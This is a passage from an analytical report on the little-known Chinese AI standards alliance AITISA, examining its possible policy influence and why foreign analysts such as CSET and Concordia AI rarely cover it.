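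However, neither route requires AITISA. The State Council published its plan eight months before AITISA's first known activity, so Gao's work on it cannot count as the alliance's. BAAI and Peking University joined the safety network in their own names, AITISA is not among the eight members listed, and the text released in 2025 came from AIIA's commitments. AITISA may have helped informally by keeping researchers and companies in contact, but Gao and Huang could already do that through Peking University and the AVS workgroup. The evidence therefore supports some influence by Gao, BAAI and Peking University, but not yet by AITISA as a body. A national privacy standard that cited T/AI 110.1, or a TC260 drafting list that included AITISA, would change that assessment.

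## How do foreign analysts describe AITISA?

Foreign analysts rarely describe AITISA, and when they refer to it, they usually don't name it. The fullest description from a foreign research group seems to be Ben Murphy's biographical note on Huang Tiejun for CSET. Analytics India Magazine wrote more, but its subject was OpenI. English-language research on Chinese AI alliances focuses on AIIA, and research on Chinese AI safety on TC260, CAICT and a few laboratories.

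### CSET's study of AIIA

The most detailed English-language study of a Chinese AI alliance is CSET's May 2021 data brief by Ngor Luong and Zachary Arnold. It is about AIIA, and AITISA does not appear in its text, appendices or endnotes.

Luong and Arnold took AIIA's membership list from its website in March 2020. It had 567 entries, although AIIA claimed 630 members. They looked up each one in company websites, news reports and investment databases, and recorded where it was based, who owned it and what it sold. Companies made up 511 of the members, academic institutions 31 and government bodies 21. The state's share was much larger at the top of the alliance than at the bottom:

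| Membership tier | Members | State-owned firms and government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-chairs | 28 | Nearly half |
| Board members | 189 | 19% |
| Ordinary members | 350 | 9% |

From this, CSET inferred that AIIA's activities reflect the central government's priorities, possibly more than the industry's where the two diverge. Seat counts can't show whose views prevail within an alliance, but there is other evidence of state influence. Winners of AIIA's competitions receive public money. The start-up iDeepWise won AIIA's 2018 medical AI contest and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million in research subsidies over three years and 20 million in investment from a state-backed fund.

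The study gives a total of 439 members in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou, but its counts for those cities (244, 89, 36 and 30) add up to 399. The lower number must be right, because it fits the 71% that CSET reports. With 439, the total for all the groups of cities would be 602, more members than the list contains.

The facts about individual companies also apply to AITISA, since Baidu and Tencent are large, diversified firms whichever alliance they join. Foreign membership in AITISA would not be surprising, since AIIA had 27 foreign companies. CSET also says that a government sponsor usually sets up a Chinese industry alliance, helps to pay for it and supervises its decisions. That makes it more plausible that MOST did the same for AITISA, but it is weaker evidence than a founding document would be.

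AIIA's membership proportions can't be applied to AITISA. AITISA has no known membership list that anyone could code in the same way, and its known leaders come from a university and a government-funded laboratory, whereas AIIA's vice-chairs include state-owned telecoms and aerospace companies. Only about 2% of AIIA's 158 specialist AI companies worked on general-purpose tools and frameworks, the kind of technology that OpenI and the neural network standard deal with. An alliance built around such tools would probably have a different mix of members.

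CSET's brief may refer to AITISA indirectly in an endnote, which quotes the State Council's 2017 plan calling for companies, universities and institutes to establish an "AI Industry and Technology Innovation Alliance of China". That name doesn't quite match either alliance, since it combines AITISA's "technology innovation" with AIIA's "China". Luong and Arnold used the passage to show that the plan promoted alliances in general, and then turned to AIIA as their case. But according to another of their endnotes, a 2016 government plan had already called for AIIA's establishment, so the 2017 plan could have meant a different alliance. Gao Wen, who reportedly helped draft the 2017 plan, went on to chair AITISA, whose name is very similar to the one in the plan. This suggests that the plan meant AITISA, but confirming it would take a founding document from AITISA that cites the passage.

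### AITISA in CSET's translations

CSET has also translated the main planning documents for Chinese AI standards. One of them, CESI's 2021 white paper, doesn't name AITISA, but it lists T/AI 110.1, the visual privacy standard that is probably AITISA's, in a table of group standards without issuers.

CSET's introduction to the translation describes the appendices as listing "all of China's current and planned AI standards", but they omit T/AI 110.1, which would belong under the security and privacy heading in the detailed appendix. A researcher who trusted the introduction and searched only the appendices would find no T/AI standard.

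More than 50 organisations worked on the white paper, including CAICT, Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and IBM. Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, the two institutions closest to AITISA, were not among them. Yet CESI included the neural network standard, whose drafters those two institutions later headed, among ten standards to promote in the near future. English readers could find the standard in the white paper, but nothing there connected it to AITISA.

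AITISA's absence from the two national guides to AI standards is only weak evidence that the government thought it unimportant, because the guides sort standards by subject and don't assign them to alliances. The Standardization Administration of China's 2020 guide and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2024 guide both call for standards on the "expression and compression" of neural network models, which is one of the main subjects of AITISA's circle. The 2024 guide names no alliance, not even AIIA. It mentions industry associations only to give them the job of promoting the standards and training companies in them. Its target for 2026 is more than 50 new national and industry standards, so a group standard from AITISA wouldn't count towards it.

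### AITISA and the maps of Chinese AI safety

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, writes about Chinese AI safety for foreign readers and strongly influences what they know about it. It briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute, on the 2023 edition of its main report.

The next edition, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), noted in its summary that several influential industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI safety and security, but that they worked mainly on content and data security and much less on frontier AI. It singled out AIIA and the Cyber Security Association of China.

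AITISA's known work falls outside the scope Concordia AI chose for its report. The report covers the most capable general-purpose models and specialised systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It leaves out most of AI security, including data security. Neither a standard on privacy in images nor a format for storing and compressing convolutional networks fits that scope.

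The report's method of finding important research groups also favours bodies that publish papers. Concordia AI collected papers on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024 and looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the research. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers held such a position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, including at least two at Peking University, the university of AITISA's leaders. An alliance such as AITISA could not qualify by writing standards, whatever their quality.

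The same Concordia AI report does cover two international standards on testing generative AI and large language models, which the World Digital Technology Academy published in April 2024. Ant Group employees wrote most of one, and the other includes tests for "excessive agency", meaning that a system does more than its users intended. If AITISA had published a similar standard, it would have been an obvious candidate for inclusion.

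More recent coverage has moved further from AITISA's subjects. From May to October 2026, the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* were mostly about talks between China and the United States, open-weight models, TC260's new framework and the risk of losing control of AI. No headline mentioned an industry alliance.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, and the Carnegie Endowment, which published Sheehan and Singer's study of Chinese views on AI risk, similarly focus on CAICT, TC260, BAAI and the China AI Safety and Development Association rather than AITISA. That focus is reasonable for readers who want to know who writes China's rules, who tests its models, or whom a foreign safety institute should contact, because AITISA has no known role in these areas. DigiChina also focused on AIIA rather than AITISA in 2019, when it translated AIIA's draft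 pledge.

An analyst's description of BAAI's safety research gives no information about AITISA. Because BAAI has ties to the alliance, readers who see BAAI on these maps may wrongly assume that the maps cover AITISA too.

### How the name disappeared in 2019

AITISA's best chance of wider recognition was the release of the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. The principles listed it as an endorser, but Xinhua's English report referred instead to "an AI industrial league" involving Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. "League" is a fair translation of the Chinese word for alliance, but a search for AITISA's name would not find the report.

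The description also fits AIIA, since the AIIA membership list that CSET studied included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. A careful reader trying to identify the league could easily have picked AIIA instead.

Later reports left out the league, a little-known alliance, and said that the three famous companies had endorsed the principles. But an alliance's endorsement does not commit each of its members, who may not even have been asked. An assessment of the companies' safety commitments should therefore not count this endorsement unless the companies themselves have said they support the principles.

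Xinhua's wording is some evidence that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent took part in AITISA, whose membership is otherwise hard to establish. It doesn't show whether they were full members or had any say in the endorsement.

### Why is there so little coverage?

For safety analysts, the likeliest reason is AITISA's low activity on frontier AI risk. One endorsement in 2019 is not much to write about.

That doesn't explain why specialists in standards and industrial policy pay AITISA so little attention. Its technical focus is part of the reason, since a format for neural networks is of less obvious political interest than a subsidy or a safety test. But CSET translated an entire white paper on technical standards, so technical material alone doesn't put analysts off.

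Visibility probably matters more. China had 190 AI industry alliances in 2019, up from 83 two years earlier, according to figures from a Chinese research centre that CSET cites. Most have received little foreign attention, but AIIA is the exception. It has strong government backing, hosted 40 AI conferences in 2019, and published a long list of members for researchers to analyse. Foreign coverage has continued, with SESEC devoting a report to AIIA in November 2024 and covering its plenaries in February and April 2026.

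A shortage of English sources would affect journalists and general readers, but it is a weaker explanation for Luong and Arnold, who worked largely from Chinese websites, and for Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. For these analysts, the problem would be a shortage of public material in any language, such as a membership list, annual reports or a catalogue of standards that names the issuer of each one.

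There is a real risk of confusing AITISA with AIIA, whose own English name varies. A 2026 SESEC article used both "Industry Alliance" and "Industry Development Alliance" for AIIA in its headline and first sentence. But if confusion were a main cause of the thin coverage, foreign writers would probably have credited AIIA with OpenI, the T/AI standards or the 2019 endorsement, and no clear example has come to light. In the best-documented mistake, the credit went to Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.
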